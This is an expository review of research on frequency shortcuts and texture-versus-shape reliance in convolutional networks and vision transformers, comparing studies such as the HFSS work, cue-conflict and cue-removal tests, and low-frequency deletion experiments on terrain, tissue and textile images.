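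Airliners on ImageNet-10 may be a second example. ResNet50 recognised 45 of the 50 airliners in whole photographs but all 50 after filtering with the HFSS map. Its 2023 airliner map had already produced many false alarms. Airliners often appear against an empty sky, and a picture with most of its frequencies removed may resemble one. If so, ResNet50 would also label many filtered images of trucks and frogs "airliner". The group could check this by running the network on filtered images of the other nine classes.

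### More parameters, more shortcuts?

Among ResNet18 (about 12 million parameters), ResNet50 (about 26 million) and ViT-B (about 86 million), the larger network has more ImageNet-1k shortcut classes at most thresholds. CCT, the fourth network, has the most shortcut classes but may be smaller than ResNet50. The 2025 paper doesn't specify which version of CCT it used, but the one trained on ImageNet in *Escaping the Big Data Paradigm with Compact Transformers* has 22 million parameters, about a quarter as many as ViT-B.

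The results support the modest claim that a larger network does not necessarily avoid frequency shortcuts. They don't show that size causes them. On CIFAR-10, where the group trained three ResNets with the same settings, the trend even ran the other way:

| | ResNet18 | ResNet34 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average TPR on filtered images | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Classes with a TPR of at least 0.6 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
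| TPR for airplane | 0.71 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| TPR for bird | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.86 |

The two larger networks had fewer strong shortcuts than ResNet18, but they recognised nearly every filtered airplane image. All three networks had strong shortcuts for airplane and bird, which suggests that these two shortcuts come from the photographs. Network size seems to affect how many other classes have strong shortcuts, although the results don't separate its effect from chance differences in training.

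For the ImageNet-1k comparison, the group took the trained ResNets and ViT-B from timm, a public library of image models, and CCT from its developers. The networks therefore differ in their training as well as their architecture. Training can vary a great deal even for one design. *Escaping the Big Data Paradigm with Compact Transformers* lists two ResNet50s with the same number of parameters. One was trained for 120 passes through ImageNet and has an accuracy of 77.15%, while the other was trained for 300 passes with a newer recipe and has an accuracy of 79.80%.

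Training can also change which frequencies a network uses. Gavrikov and Keuper compared 48 ResNet-50s. When shown only the high frequencies of images, the networks trained to resist deliberately misleading changes recognised almost none of the images, while the best of the others recognised 9% on average. At a threshold of 0.5, ResNet50 has 33 shortcut classes and ViT-B has 54. This difference could therefore come from differences in training, from attention or from both.

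CCT's lead may also come from its accuracy on whole photographs. A network that classifies these better also tends to classify filtered ones better, so some classes will pass the threshold for that reason alone. Dividing each class's TPR on filtered images by its TPR on whole ones would correct for this, but would probably not remove CCT's lead. The version of CCT described in 2021 has an accuracy of 80.67%, less than one percentage point above that of the newer ResNet50, yet CCT has more than four times as many shortcut classes at a threshold of 0.5.

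CCT's count is also hard to explain simply by architecture. CCT combines convolution with attention, but its count is far higher than those of both the pure convolutional networks and the pure transformer. Combining the two mechanisms might make a network especially good at using a few frequencies, but a training recipe that happens to encourage tolerance of missing information would explain the result equally well. Training CCT, ResNet50 and ViT-B several times each with the same recipe would show how much of the difference remains.

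### Separate maps for each network

HFSS computed separate maps for each of the four networks, and the group did not test any network with another network's maps. The counts therefore show that convolutional networks and transformers both have shortcut classes, but not whether they use the same shortcuts. For example, ViT-B might recognise a class from its coarse outline while ResNet50 recognises it from fine texture, and the class would be counted for both networks.

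An easy first step would be to compare the two models' lists of shortcut classes. At a threshold of 0.5, ResNet50 has 33 shortcut classes and ViT-B has 54. If the two lists were unrelated, they would share about two classes by chance (33 × 54 / 1,000). An overlap of 20 would be strong evidence that something about the photographs makes certain classes prone to shortcuts in both architectures. The threshold of 0.1 is less useful because about 219 classes would overlap by chance.

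Even a large overlap would not show that the networks use the same frequencies for a given class. Showing that would require testing each network on the other's maps. HFSS makes this experiment more informative than it was in 2023, because a network's failure on the other's maps would be less likely to result from a poor map. Finding the maps takes nine days per run, but testing a network on them takes only one pass through the filtered images of each class, or about 50,000 classifications in all. Measuring false positive rates for a thousand classes would take far more computation, since every map would have to be applied to every image, but a few hundred images from other classes would be enough for each map to reveal whether the network assigns that label by default.

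## Whether the transformer relies on shape or on texture

A convolutional network and a transformer that both recognise container ships from a few frequencies may still differ in whether they use shape or texture. Wang and colleagues describe the Siamese cat shortcut as shape-based and the zebra and container ship shortcuts as texture-based. They write that ViT-B also uses shortcuts based on shape or texture, but they did not test which.

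### How the shortcuts got their labels

The shape and texture labels are based mainly on inspecting filtered pictures and comparing average spectra. The shift from the ship shortcut to the cat shortcut under SIN training gives them some support. The most direct evidence comes from a single photograph of zebra-patterned clothes, tested on only one network.

Just as no frequency map can separate a zebra from the grass, none can separate an outline from a surface pattern. Suppose a photograph of a ship is the sum of three layers, one for the ship's outline, one for its surface and one for the background. Then at every frequency

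$$F(k_x,k_y)=F_{\text{outline}}(k_x,k_y)+F_{\text{surface}}(k_x,k_y)+F_{\text{background}}(k_x,k_y)$$

and a mask either keeps the whole sum or deletes it. A row of 12 containers across the picture puts energy at 12 cycles per width, but so do the ends of the hull and the masts. The horizontal lines that set container ships apart in the average spectra could come from the containers, the deck or the horizon. Trailer trucks have a similar average spectrum, according to the paper's appendix, although a truck usually carries one large box and not a stack of them. For trucks, the lines may well belong to the outline.

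The same frequencies can also carry colour, since the mask applies to each colour channel separately. If the mask keeps the zero frequency, the filtered picture keeps its average colour. Wang and colleagues accept that a shortcut can consist of colour, but they don't identify a class where it does.

### The cue-conflict test

Many researchers have believed that convolutional networks rely more on texture and transformers more on shape. The belief about convolutional networks comes mostly from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), which introduced the cue-conflict test. In this test, an algorithm repaints one picture in the style of another, so that the shape belongs to one class and the texture to another. The best-known example is a cat with the skin of an elephant. A ResNet-50 gave the plain photograph of the cat 71.1% for "tabby cat", but it gave the repainted cat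 63.9% for "Indian elephant", with no kind of cat among its top three answers. People mostly relied on shape in the paper's experiments, which included 97 observers and 48,560 trials.

The same paper showed that the preference was not fixed. A ResNet-50 trained on stylised images learned to classify by shape.

The belief that transformers rely on shape comes partly from attention's ability to relate distant parts of an image, which seems well suited to using an object's overall form. In *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) describe and test a common conjecture that this ability gives transformers more robust features.

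### Transformers with the same weaknesses

Pinto and colleagues compared nine convolutional networks with four transformers. The convolutional networks were six versions of BiT, a family of enlarged ResNets, and three of ConvNeXt, a newer design that borrows training methods and components from transformers but has no attention. The transformers were two ViTs and two Swins. Swins compute attention inside small windows that shift from layer to layer. All thirteen models were pretrained on ImageNet-21k and then fine-tuned on the smaller ImageNet-1k.

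Simplicity bias was measured by training for three passes on images that join a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle, then repeating Shah and colleagues' shuffling test on such images. If a network uses only the digit, its accuracy should fall to about 50% when the digits are shuffled and stay near 100% when the photographs are shuffled.

The background test uses ImageNet-9, in which objects appear on backgrounds taken from other photographs. The gap in the table is the accuracy on backgrounds from the same class minus the accuracy on backgrounds from random classes, so a smaller gap means less reliance on backgrounds. The last column gives accuracy on cue-conflict pictures, in which an object has the texture of another class. A low score there suggests that the texture misled the network.

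| Network | Parameters (millions) | Digits shuffled | Photographs shuffled | Background gap | Cue conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, smallest | 25 | 48.4% | 100% | 7.0 | 31.1% |
| BiT, largest | 936 | 48.2% | 100% | 5.8 | 37.2% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 88 | 48.3% | 99.9% | 3.5 | 30.6% |
| ConvNeXt-XL | 348 | 48.8% | 99.7% | 2.9 | 37.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 86 | 48.6% | 99.8% | 4.3 | 30.8% |
| ViT-L/16 | 304 | 52.8% | 95.7% | 4.0 | 47.2% |
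| Swin-B | 87 | 48.8% | 99.6% | 4.5 | 27.0% |
| Swin-L | 195 | 48.7% | 99.7% | 4.5 | 30.1% |

ViT-B made almost as little use of the photographs as the convolutional networks did. Its attention maps show no particular focus in the first layer and increasing attention to the digit in later layers. On backgrounds, ViT-B did better than the BiTs and worse than all three ConvNeXts. On cue conflict, it matched ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network of about the same size. Pinto and colleagues conclude that attention alone does not prevent any of these biases. Wang and colleagues cite this work as agreeing with their own result for ViT-B.

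The exception is ViT-L, which scored far higher than any other network on cue conflict and made slight use of the photographs in the digit test. Attention alone can't explain this, because ViT-B has the same kind of attention and scored 16 points lower. Size may have helped, since the largest network in each of the four families had that family's best cue-conflict score. But a BiT with three times as many parameters as ViT-L scored ten points lower.

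These comparisons deliberately leave each network with its usual training recipe, so they help someone choose among existing networks but do not isolate the effect of architecture. In the cue-conflict column, accuracy alone also does not show whether a network's wrong answers name the texture's class or an unrelated class.

### Objections to mixing two cues

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that cue conflict is a poor way to measure what a network relies on. A network may choose texture because repainting the picture makes texture more prominent, rather than because it needs texture to recognise ordinary photographs. The test also doesn't measure colour as a separate cue.

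Critics have three complaints about the pictures used to compare shape with texture and about the experiment with people. The "texture" that the algorithm copies includes colours and pieces of outline, so an answer of "elephant" may not be due to texture alone. The algorithm also spreads this texture over the background, so it covers much more of the picture than the shape does. The people in the original study answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape when they were unsure.

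Good evidence supports the complaint about backgrounds. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports a version of the test without background texture. This change raised the shape bias of ordinary networks by as much as training on stylised images had raised it on the original pictures. The networks themselves had not changed, so much of their apparent preference for texture must have come from how the pictures were made.

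### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues removed cues from photographs instead of setting them against each other. They took 800 photographs, 50 from each of 16 everyday categories, and made four altered versions of each:

- For global shape, they cut the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the blocks.
- For local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid.
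- For texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but largely preserves strong edges.
- For colour, they converted the picture to greyscale.

Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose from written category names, which avoids the problem with the icons. The score is accuracy on the altered pictures divided by accuracy on the originals, so a score of 1 means that removing the cue did not reduce accuracy.

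| | Global shape removed | Local shape removed | Texture removed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| ResNet50, standard training | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| EfficientNet | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| ViT | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| DeiT | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
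| CLIP's ViT | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The standard ResNet50 kept 80% of its accuracy without texture but only 28% without local shape. Burgert and colleagues therefore reject the idea that convolutional networks are inherently biased towards texture. They argue that the older networks depend on local shape, and that cue-conflict tests made this look like reliance on texture because the copied style contains pieces of outline.

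Training affects the score without local shape more than the choice between a ResNet50 and a ViT does. Modern training raised the ResNet50's score from 0.28 to 0.62, nearly level with the ViT's 0.64. This training makes 600 passes through ImageNet instead of 100, and it blends images, pastes parts of one into another and erases random areas. Two other models with the ViT's architecture but different training scored higher. DeiT scored 0.73, and CLIP's ViT, which learned from pictures and captions, matched people at 0.76.

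Architecture may still matter. EfficientNet, a convolutional network also trained on a much larger image collection, scored only 0.24 without local shape, while every transformer in the study scored above 0.6. But the networks were trained differently, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gap is due to attention.

### How fair the removal test is

Burgert and colleagues measured how much texture and shape remained in their altered pictures, using two measures of fine detail and two of edge structure, each divided by its value for the original picture. The bilateral filter, which removes texture, left 52% of it, while shuffling a 6 × 6 grid left only 18% of the shape. A network may therefore lose more accuracy after shuffling partly because shuffling destroys more. Comparing two networks on the same altered pictures avoids this problem, so the similarity between ViT and the modern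 ResNet50 is better supported than the claim that either needs shape more than texture.

Shuffling also creates false edges where the blocks meet. As a control, Burgert and colleagues drew these edges on unshuffled pictures. With an 8 × 8 grid, the edges alone lowered the standard ResNet50's score to 0.54, compared with 0.07 after full shuffling. The modern ResNet50 scored 0.55 with the edges alone and 0.34 after full shuffling. False edges therefore do not explain the whole effect, but they could account for about two-thirds of it in the modern network. The published control includes no transformer and no 6 × 6 grid.

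Learning from pictures with pasted and erased areas gives a network practice with broken-up images, so modern training may help for a reason that has little to do with shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that the similarity between the two kinds of image may affect the results. This practice may also explain why ViT-B did well on filtered photographs in the 2023 transfer test, if its unreported training used such methods.

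Most of the 800 photographs were chosen because a ResNet50 had classified them with high confidence. On the full ImageNet-1k set, a ResNet50's average score without texture was 0.62, compared with 0.80 for the standard network on the chosen photographs. The average without local shape was 0.24. By this measure, local shape still matters more than texture, but texture matters more than the smaller test suggests. This is probably because the full set includes many classes, such as similar dog breeds, that differ in fine surface detail.

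### The same network on different kinds of image

Burgert and colleagues also kept the architecture fixed and changed the images. They trained ResNet50s on five sets of ordinary photographs, five of medical images and five of satellite or aerial images. Because these sets have different numbers of classes, they adjusted the score for guessing:

$$\text{relative accuracy}=\frac{A_{\text{altered}}-A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{chance}}}$$

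If a ten-class network falls from 90% to 50%, for example, its relative accuracy is (0.5 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.5.

The networks for ordinary photographs lost the most performance when the shape was broken up. Those for medical images depended more on colour, which helps to identify skin lesions and stained tissue, though results varied widely between datasets. The networks for satellite images depended most on texture, and noticeably on colour. Relying on texture makes sense for classes such as farmland and housing, which have a typical surface pattern but no typical outline. Şirin and colleagues point out that most earlier work on texture bias assumes pictures of single objects, in which shape is the natural cue.

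These results are strong evidence that the same architecture can learn to rely on different cues. They support the view of Wang and colleagues that shortcuts depend on the data, although they concern broad kinds of cue rather than small sets of frequencies. Pretraining also affects which cues a network relies on. When the satellite networks started from ImageNet weights, they lost up to 7% more accuracy without shape and up to 20% less without texture or colour. Burgert and colleagues did not repeat this comparison with a transformer.

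### Showing each cue on its own

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, agree that the cue-conflict test is unreliable. People identified the texture only 42% of the time. When convolutional networks could choose among all thousand ImageNet labels, they named the shape's class in 4% of the cue-conflict pictures and the texture's class in 21%. The remaining three-quarters of their answers matched neither cue. The usual shape-bias score hides these misses because it counts only answers that match one of the cues. A network that gets 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures right has the same score as one that gets 80% and 20% right.

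Kim and colleagues made 6,000 pictures that each show one cue. The shape pictures are white contours on black, and the texture pictures are rearranged patches from inside an object. They scored networks by the rank *r* of the correct label in the full list of answers:

$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

A picture adds 1 if the correct label comes first, 1/2 if it comes second and 1/100 if it comes hundredth.

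| Network | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-50, stylised images added | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| ViT-B | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Swin-B | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| BagNet-9 | 0.05 | 0.72 |

The ordinary ResNet-50 was about equally sensitive to shape and texture. ViT-B was more sensitive to both, which does not fit the idea that transformers gain sensitivity to one cue by losing sensitivity to the other. The ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe scored higher than ViT-B on both. Kim and colleagues advise against comparing convolutional networks with transformers in their results because the transformers were trained with stronger augmentation. The modern ResNet-50 is a fairer comparison in that respect because its recipe also mixes images, but the two recipes still differ.

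Architecture can limit which cues a network uses. BagNet-9, a convolutional network with a receptive field only 9 pixels wide, recognised textures well but hardly any shapes. Across convolutional networks trained with the same basic augmentation, shape sensitivity rose with receptive field size (rank correlation 0.94). A ResNet-50 has a receptive field wider than its input image, so it does not have BagNet-9's limitation.

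Adding stylised images raised the ResNet-50's shape sensitivity by 0.17 but lowered its texture sensitivity by only 0.06. If SIN training had the same effect on Wang and colleagues' ResNet18, which supplied the maps for the transfer test, that network could still use many textures, and its failure on filtered ships would need a more specific explanation than a general loss of texture sensitivity.

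For this test, Kim and colleagues chose ten classes with distinctive shapes, such as hourglass, and ten others with distinctive textures, such as strawberry. The scores therefore measure how well a network can use each cue when that cue is clear, but not which cue it uses for a class that has both.

### Why the accounts of texture bias disagree

*Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, the paper that introduced HFSS, calls frequency shortcuts "an explicit cause of the texture-bias of ImageNet models". Burgert and colleagues deny that convolutional networks have an inherent texture bias. These claims conflict partly because different kinds of test measure different things.

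| Test | What counts as texture | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency filtering | whatever looks like a surface pattern in the filtered pictures | whether a few frequencies are enough |
| Cue conflict | the style that an algorithm copies from another picture | which of two cues wins |
| Removing cues | fine detail that a smoothing filter weakens | how much accuracy depends on the cue |
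| Showing cues separately | rearranged patches from inside an object | how well the network recognises each cue alone |

A network can show a texture shortcut in the filtering test and still lose little accuracy when texture is removed. For example, a network that can identify a zebra by either its stripes or its outline can do without one of them. The two studies also define texture differently. A bilateral filter tends to preserve high-contrast edges, so broad stripes and the sides of containers probably survive it. What Wang and colleagues call the texture of a ship could therefore count as local shape for Burgert and colleagues.

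Burgert and colleagues list zebra, corn, spider's web and stone wall among the classes for which a ResNet50 relies unusually little on local shape. Shuffling the blocks of a zebra image leaves plenty of stripes, which the network can evidently still use. This result comes from a different method and a network trained on a thousand classes, and it supports the texture label for the zebra shortcut.

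More of the dispute comes from the word "inherent". The HFSS paper is about trained networks, and it reports shortcuts in both transformers and convolutional networks. If those shortcuts come from the photographs, they are not evidence of a bias built into convolution. The original cue-conflict paper had already shown that a ResNet-50 could learn to use shape.

The remaining disagreement is about how much networks trained on ImageNet use texture in practice. The HFSS paper's evidence is indirect. It found that classes with shortcuts did worse than other classes on paintings, cartoons and similar renditions, and attributed this to missing texture. But such pictures also change colours, backgrounds and outlines, and the paper itself suggests that colour cues explain part of the drop in performance on black-and-white sketches. Kim and colleagues found a different weakness in the removal test,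 which did not show the expected shift towards shape in networks whose training encouraged the use of shape.

Each account could be right about different classes. In the removal test, a ResNet50 relied more on local shape than on texture for 88% of ImageNet classes, which leaves about 120 classes where it did not. HFSS found 33 classes that a ResNet50 recognises at least half the time from about 5% of the frequencies. If the two groups of classes were unrelated, about four of the 33 would be among the 120. An overlap of 20 or more would be good evidence that strong frequency shortcuts are mostly textures. The same comparison for ViT-B would need removal scores for each class, which Burgert and colleagues report only for the ResNet50.

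## Image sets on which both architectures lean on the same low frequencies

The tests of shape and texture mostly used photographs of single objects, which contain many cues. Tissue slides, fabrics and patches of ground have no characteristic outline, so a network has to classify them by colour, shading and fine pattern. Şirin and colleagues trained two convolutional networks and two transformers on such images, and all four relied most on the lowest frequencies. Every network started from random weights and learned from the same images, a control that the 2023 transfer test lacked.

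### Removing frequencies one diagonal at a time

Şirin and colleagues used the discrete cosine transform (DCT), a relative of the Fourier transform best known from JPEG compression. For one colour channel of a square image, the usual formula is

$$C(k_x,k_y)=a_{k_x}a_{k_y}\sum_{n_x=0}^{N-1}\sum_{n_y=0}^{N-1} f(n_x,n_y)\cos\frac{\pi(2n_x+1)k_x}{2N}\,\cos\frac{\pi(2n_y+1)k_y}{2N}$$

where the factors *a* are scaling constants. Here *k<sub>x</sub>* and *k<sub>y</sub>* count half-cycles across the width and height. Şirin and colleagues transformed the whole image at once and grouped the coefficients into diagonals, each with the same sum *k<sub>x</sub>* + *k<sub>y</sub>*. A 224-pixel image has 447 diagonals.

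The four lowest diagonals contain only 10 of the 50,176 coefficients. The first diagonal is a single coefficient, for which both cosines equal 1, so it gives the channel's average brightness. The three channels' averages set the picture's overall brightness and tint. The second diagonal has two coefficients, one for gradual change from left to right and one for change from top to bottom.

In the deletion test, Şirin and colleagues removed one diagonal *d* from the test images and recorded how much accuracy a trained network lost. They call this loss the diagonal's accuracy contribution:

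$$g_d=\text{accuracy on whole images}-\text{accuracy without diagonal } d$$

In the retraining test, the lowest diagonals were removed from both the training and test images, and a new network was trained from scratch for each number of diagonals removed.

Like the 2023 ranking, the deletion test may overrate strong components. A network may fail on images without their average brightness because it was not trained on such images. Retraining avoids this problem because the new network is trained on the same kind of images it is tested on. If the new network is more accurate than the original, the low frequencies had kept the original from learning more useful features.

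### A definition that requires harm

Under Şirin and colleagues' definition, a network has a low-frequency shortcut only if contributions are skewed towards the lowest frequencies and retraining without some of those frequencies improves ordinary accuracy. The 2023 criterion of Wang and colleagues, a high true positive rate together with a high false positive rate, covers both low and high frequencies and does not test whether the network would do better without them.

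Heavy reliance on certain frequencies counts as a shortcut only if it is harmful. ResNet-50 relied mostly on low frequencies to classify galaxies by shape and satellite images by land use, but retraining it without them lowered its accuracy by about one percentage point. Şirin and colleagues therefore do not count these cases as shortcuts. The low frequencies in those images seem to carry information that the network cannot fully replace.

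Their definition also applies to a whole task, while the 2023 definition applies to a single class. A network could rely on a harmful shortcut for two kinds of fabric and use low frequencies appropriately for the other 25, and the overall accuracy would combine both cases.

### Four networks and three kinds of image

The main experiments used about 77,000 images of bowel tissue in 14 classes, 350,000 of textiles in 27 classes and 30,000 of terrain in 40 classes. The convolutional networks were ResNet-50 (25.6 million parameters) and MobileNet-V3 (2.5 million), and the transformers were ViT-Small (22 million) and ViT-Tiny (5.7 million). In all 12 combinations of network and image set, the lowest frequencies contributed most to accuracy. In 10 of the 12, retraining without some of those frequencies improved accuracy.

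On the Terrain image set, removing a small amount of low-frequency content is enough to reduce accuracy. Each row of the table gives the average accuracy over six training settings, which differ in learning rate, weight decay or schedule. SGD and Adam are two common methods of adjusting a network's weights.

| Network and images | None removed | 1 diagonal | 4 diagonals | 8 diagonals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
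| ResNet-50 (SGD), terrain | 69.0% | 76.0% | 76.8% | 75.9% |
| ResNet-50 (Adam), terrain | 69.7% | 76.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% |
| ViT-Small, terrain | 57.5% | 60.7% | 61.1% | 61.7% |
| ViT-Small, tissue | 78.5% | 82.1% | 82.1% | 82.2% |

With SGD, ResNet-50 gained 7.7 points when four diagonals were removed, and 7.0 of those came from removing the first. The effect of removing the first diagonal is larger than any difference between training settings. Across both methods, the worst of the 12 ResNet-50s trained without it reached 73.8%, while the best of the 12 trained on whole images reached 71.3%. The small changes from removing more diagonals could be chance.

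Most of the terrain shortcut is thus the average colour of the picture. The average colour of a patch of leaves depends on the weather and the camera as well as the leaves. If this is the cause, an engineer may not need a frequency filter. Giving every picture the same average colour has the same effect as removing the first diagonal, and randomly changing brightness and tint during training might work about as well.

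ViT-Small's gain on tissue also came almost entirely from the first diagonal. Its terrain results are much noisier. With one setting, accuracy fell from 59.7% on whole images to 34.7% with three diagonals removed, then recovered to 62.5% with seven removed. Unstable training is a more likely cause than anything in the images. The result is clearer for the setting that did best on whole images, where accuracy rose from 64.4% to 73.3% with four diagonals removed.

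Şirin and colleagues chose the number of diagonals that gave the best accuracy on the validation images and reported accuracy on those same images, which slightly inflates the largest gains. But the curves were similar on separate test images, so this can't account for gains of several points.

### Why CIFAR-10 looks different

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, ResNet-50 relied on frequencies much more evenly, with the lowest 22 diagonals contributing roughly equally to accuracy. Retraining without low frequencies raised accuracy by at most 0.6 points, while repeated runs varied by about 0.3. Accuracy fell sharply when more than six diagonals were removed.

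This contrast helps to rule out the deletion test as the sole cause of the skew. Removing the average brightness distorts photographs of frogs and gravel alike, yet it did far less damage on CIFAR-10 than on the terrain images. The small size of CIFAR-10's photographs doesn't explain the difference either. When Şirin and colleagues shrank the terrain images from 224 pixels to 112 and then 56, the contribution of the lowest diagonal grew from 28% to 41% and then 47%. If size explained the difference, CIFAR-10 should have been more skewed, since its images are only 32 pixels wide.

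The same architecture therefore relied on average colour for terrain and on a wide range of frequencies for animals and vehicles. The cross-domain tests by Burgert and colleagues gave similar results for shape, texture and colour. Gradient starvation probably explains the reliance on average colour for terrain, because a network can learn simple colour differences from a few numbers, long before it learns the many fine patterns that distinguish gravel from sand.

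### Similar reliance without any transfer

Şirin and colleagues trained each network separately and tested them all with the same frequency deletions. Their results show that the same images can lead both architectures to rely similarly on low frequencies. The study did not examine whether a transformer can classify from the particular frequencies a convolutional network has learned to use, as the 2023 test did.

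Their evidence is stronger than the 2023 transfer test's in one respect. They deleted only a diagonal from each picture, so they measured what the networks rely on when everything else is still there, which the transfer test could not do.

The two networks also have little room to use the first diagonal differently, because it contains only one number per colour channel. They could find quite different patterns in the 2,500 components of a 2023 frequency map. They might still draw different conclusions from the first diagonal, with one classifying a dark picture as soil and the other as asphalt. A simple check would be to give terrain pictures the average colour of another class and count how often the two architectures make the same mistake.

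### The two exceptions

On textiles, ViT-Small and ViT-Tiny became less accurate when Şirin and colleagues removed low frequencies, while both convolutional networks became more accurate. Removing a single diagonal was enough to shift ResNet-50's reliance towards higher frequencies. ViT-Small still relied more on the lowest frequencies that remained.

Şirin and colleagues give two reasons. First, the textile pictures show people wearing the garments, so they contain more distracting low-frequency content, such as the background and the shape of the body, than a square of tissue or ground. Second, they argue that transformers prefer low frequencies more strongly because they cut the image into separate patches, whereas a convolutional network slides its filters over the whole picture in small steps and so extracts fine detail more easily.

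They conclude that low-frequency shortcuts occur in every architecture and that removing frequencies does not fix these two cases. By their own definition, though, neither transformer has a shortcut on textiles, because neither one's accuracy improved. The low frequencies may even be useful there. If some fabrics appear mostly in trousers and others mostly in dresses, the garment's outline helps to identify the fabric, and a network that is poor at recognizing the weave will lose more accuracy without the outline.

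A shortage of training images is an unlikely explanation. The textile set has about 245,000, and both transformers improved on the much smaller tissue (56,000) and terrain (24,000) sets.

### How far attention favours low frequencies

There is a mathematical basis for the view that transformers prefer low frequencies. *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) proves that the matrix of attention weights is always a low-pass filter, whatever the patches contain. The reason is that the softmax function, which produces the weights, makes them all positive and makes those for each patch add up to 1. Attention therefore replaces each patch's value with a weighted average of all the values. If *z* lists the values of one feature across the patches and *A* is the matrix of weights, then

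$$\max(Az)-\min(Az)<\max(z)-\min(z)$$

unless all the values are already equal. Patches with the values 0, 3 and 9 would all become 4 under equal weights. Differences between patches shrink, while whatever the patches have in common survives.

A transformer also has MLP layers, which process each patch separately, and the theorem does not cover them. Park and Kim (2022), in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, found that attention mostly weakened high frequencies inside the network while the MLP layers strengthened them. How strongly the MLP layers do this depends on training. Wróbel, Tabor and colleagues (2026), in *Spec²R*, compared DINO, a transformer trained without labels, with DeiT-III, a transformer of the same base size trained with labels. Attention did not raise the average frequency in either model, but the MLP layers in the middle of DeiT-III did. As a result, DeiT-III's patch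 values varied more and more sharply across the image, while DINO's became smoother.

These measurements describe variation between patches inside the network. The most useful comparison for frequencies in the image itself is in *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components*, by Bai, Yuan and colleagues (2022). They trained ViT-B, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 on ImageNet with the same augmentations. On unfiltered photographs, ViT-B was the most accurate at 82.0%, followed by ResNet-101 at 81.6% and ResNet-50 at 79.8%. ViT-B also did better than both ResNets on low frequencies alone, but worse than both on high frequencies alone. This supports Şirin and colleagues' explanation of the textile results.

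However, training can change this preference. Bai and colleagues also trained ViT-B to imitate the answers of a convolutional network, which raised its accuracy to 83.6%, mainly through better use of high frequencies. The data augmentation method RandAugment, which applies random changes such as rotations and colour shifts, helped most with high frequencies, while CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, helped most with low ones.

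Cutting the picture into patches does not destroy fine detail either. *Beyond Compression* tested how well a linear formula could recover the strength of each of a picture's frequency bands from a transformer's internal values. Averaged over the bands, the correlation between the recovered and true strengths was 0.26 to 0.42 just after the patches entered the network and 0.71 to 0.76 halfway through. Those transformers were trained on huge image collections, though, and a ViT-Small trained only on textiles may never learn to combine its patches as well.

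The choice of image set can also matter for every architecture in tasks other than classification. *Feature-Spectral Fragility in Segmentation* (2026) removed high frequencies from the internal maps of networks that outline regions in images. This hurt a convolutional network, a transformer and a state-space model (a third design) far more on one image set than on another. The transformer was the least sensitive on both sets, as one would expect if it relies less on fine detail.

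### Large pretrained transformers

Training on a much larger collection might give a network enough good features to make average colour unimportant. To test this, Şirin and colleagues froze five large pretrained transformers and trained only a final linear layer on the terrain or tissue images. DINOv2, DINOv3 and Hibou-L were pretrained on images alone, while CLIP and CONCH were pretrained to match images with text. Hibou-L and CONCH specialise in tissue slides.

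| Network | Parameters (millions) | Patch width (pixels) | Tested on | Contributions of the lowest diagonals | Accuracy as low diagonals are removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 86 | 14 | terrain | 6%, 5% | rises by up to 1.5 points |
| DINOv3 | 840 | 16 | terrain | 3%, 2.6% | stable, then falls |
| CLIP | 151 | 32 | terrain | 14%, 8%, 15%, 11% | falls sharply |
| Hibou-L | 300 | 14 | tissue | 6% to 9% | stable, then falls |
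| CONCH | 307 | 16 | tissue | heavily skewed | falls sharply |

DINOv2 still has a low-frequency shortcut, but it is much weaker than that of the ResNet-50 trained from scratch. In that ResNet-50, the lowest diagonal alone contributed 28%. DINOv3 is mostly free of the shortcut. CLIP depends heavily on low frequencies, and its performance does not recover when they are removed.

The ResNet-50 could learn new features from pictures without their average colour, but CLIP was frozen, so retraining could only reweight the features it already had. CLIP's fall in accuracy may therefore mean either that low frequencies are its best source of information about terrain or that its features work badly on pictures so unlike those it was trained on.

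Şirin and colleagues attribute DINOv3's success to its size, about ten times that of DINOv2. But DINOv3 was also trained on more images with a revised method, so the comparison doesn't isolate size. The tissue results suggest that size is not the main factor, because Hibou-L and CONCH have almost the same number of parameters but behaved very differently. CLIP and DINOv2 are also closer in size than they appear in the table, because CLIP's 151 million parameters include its text encoder.

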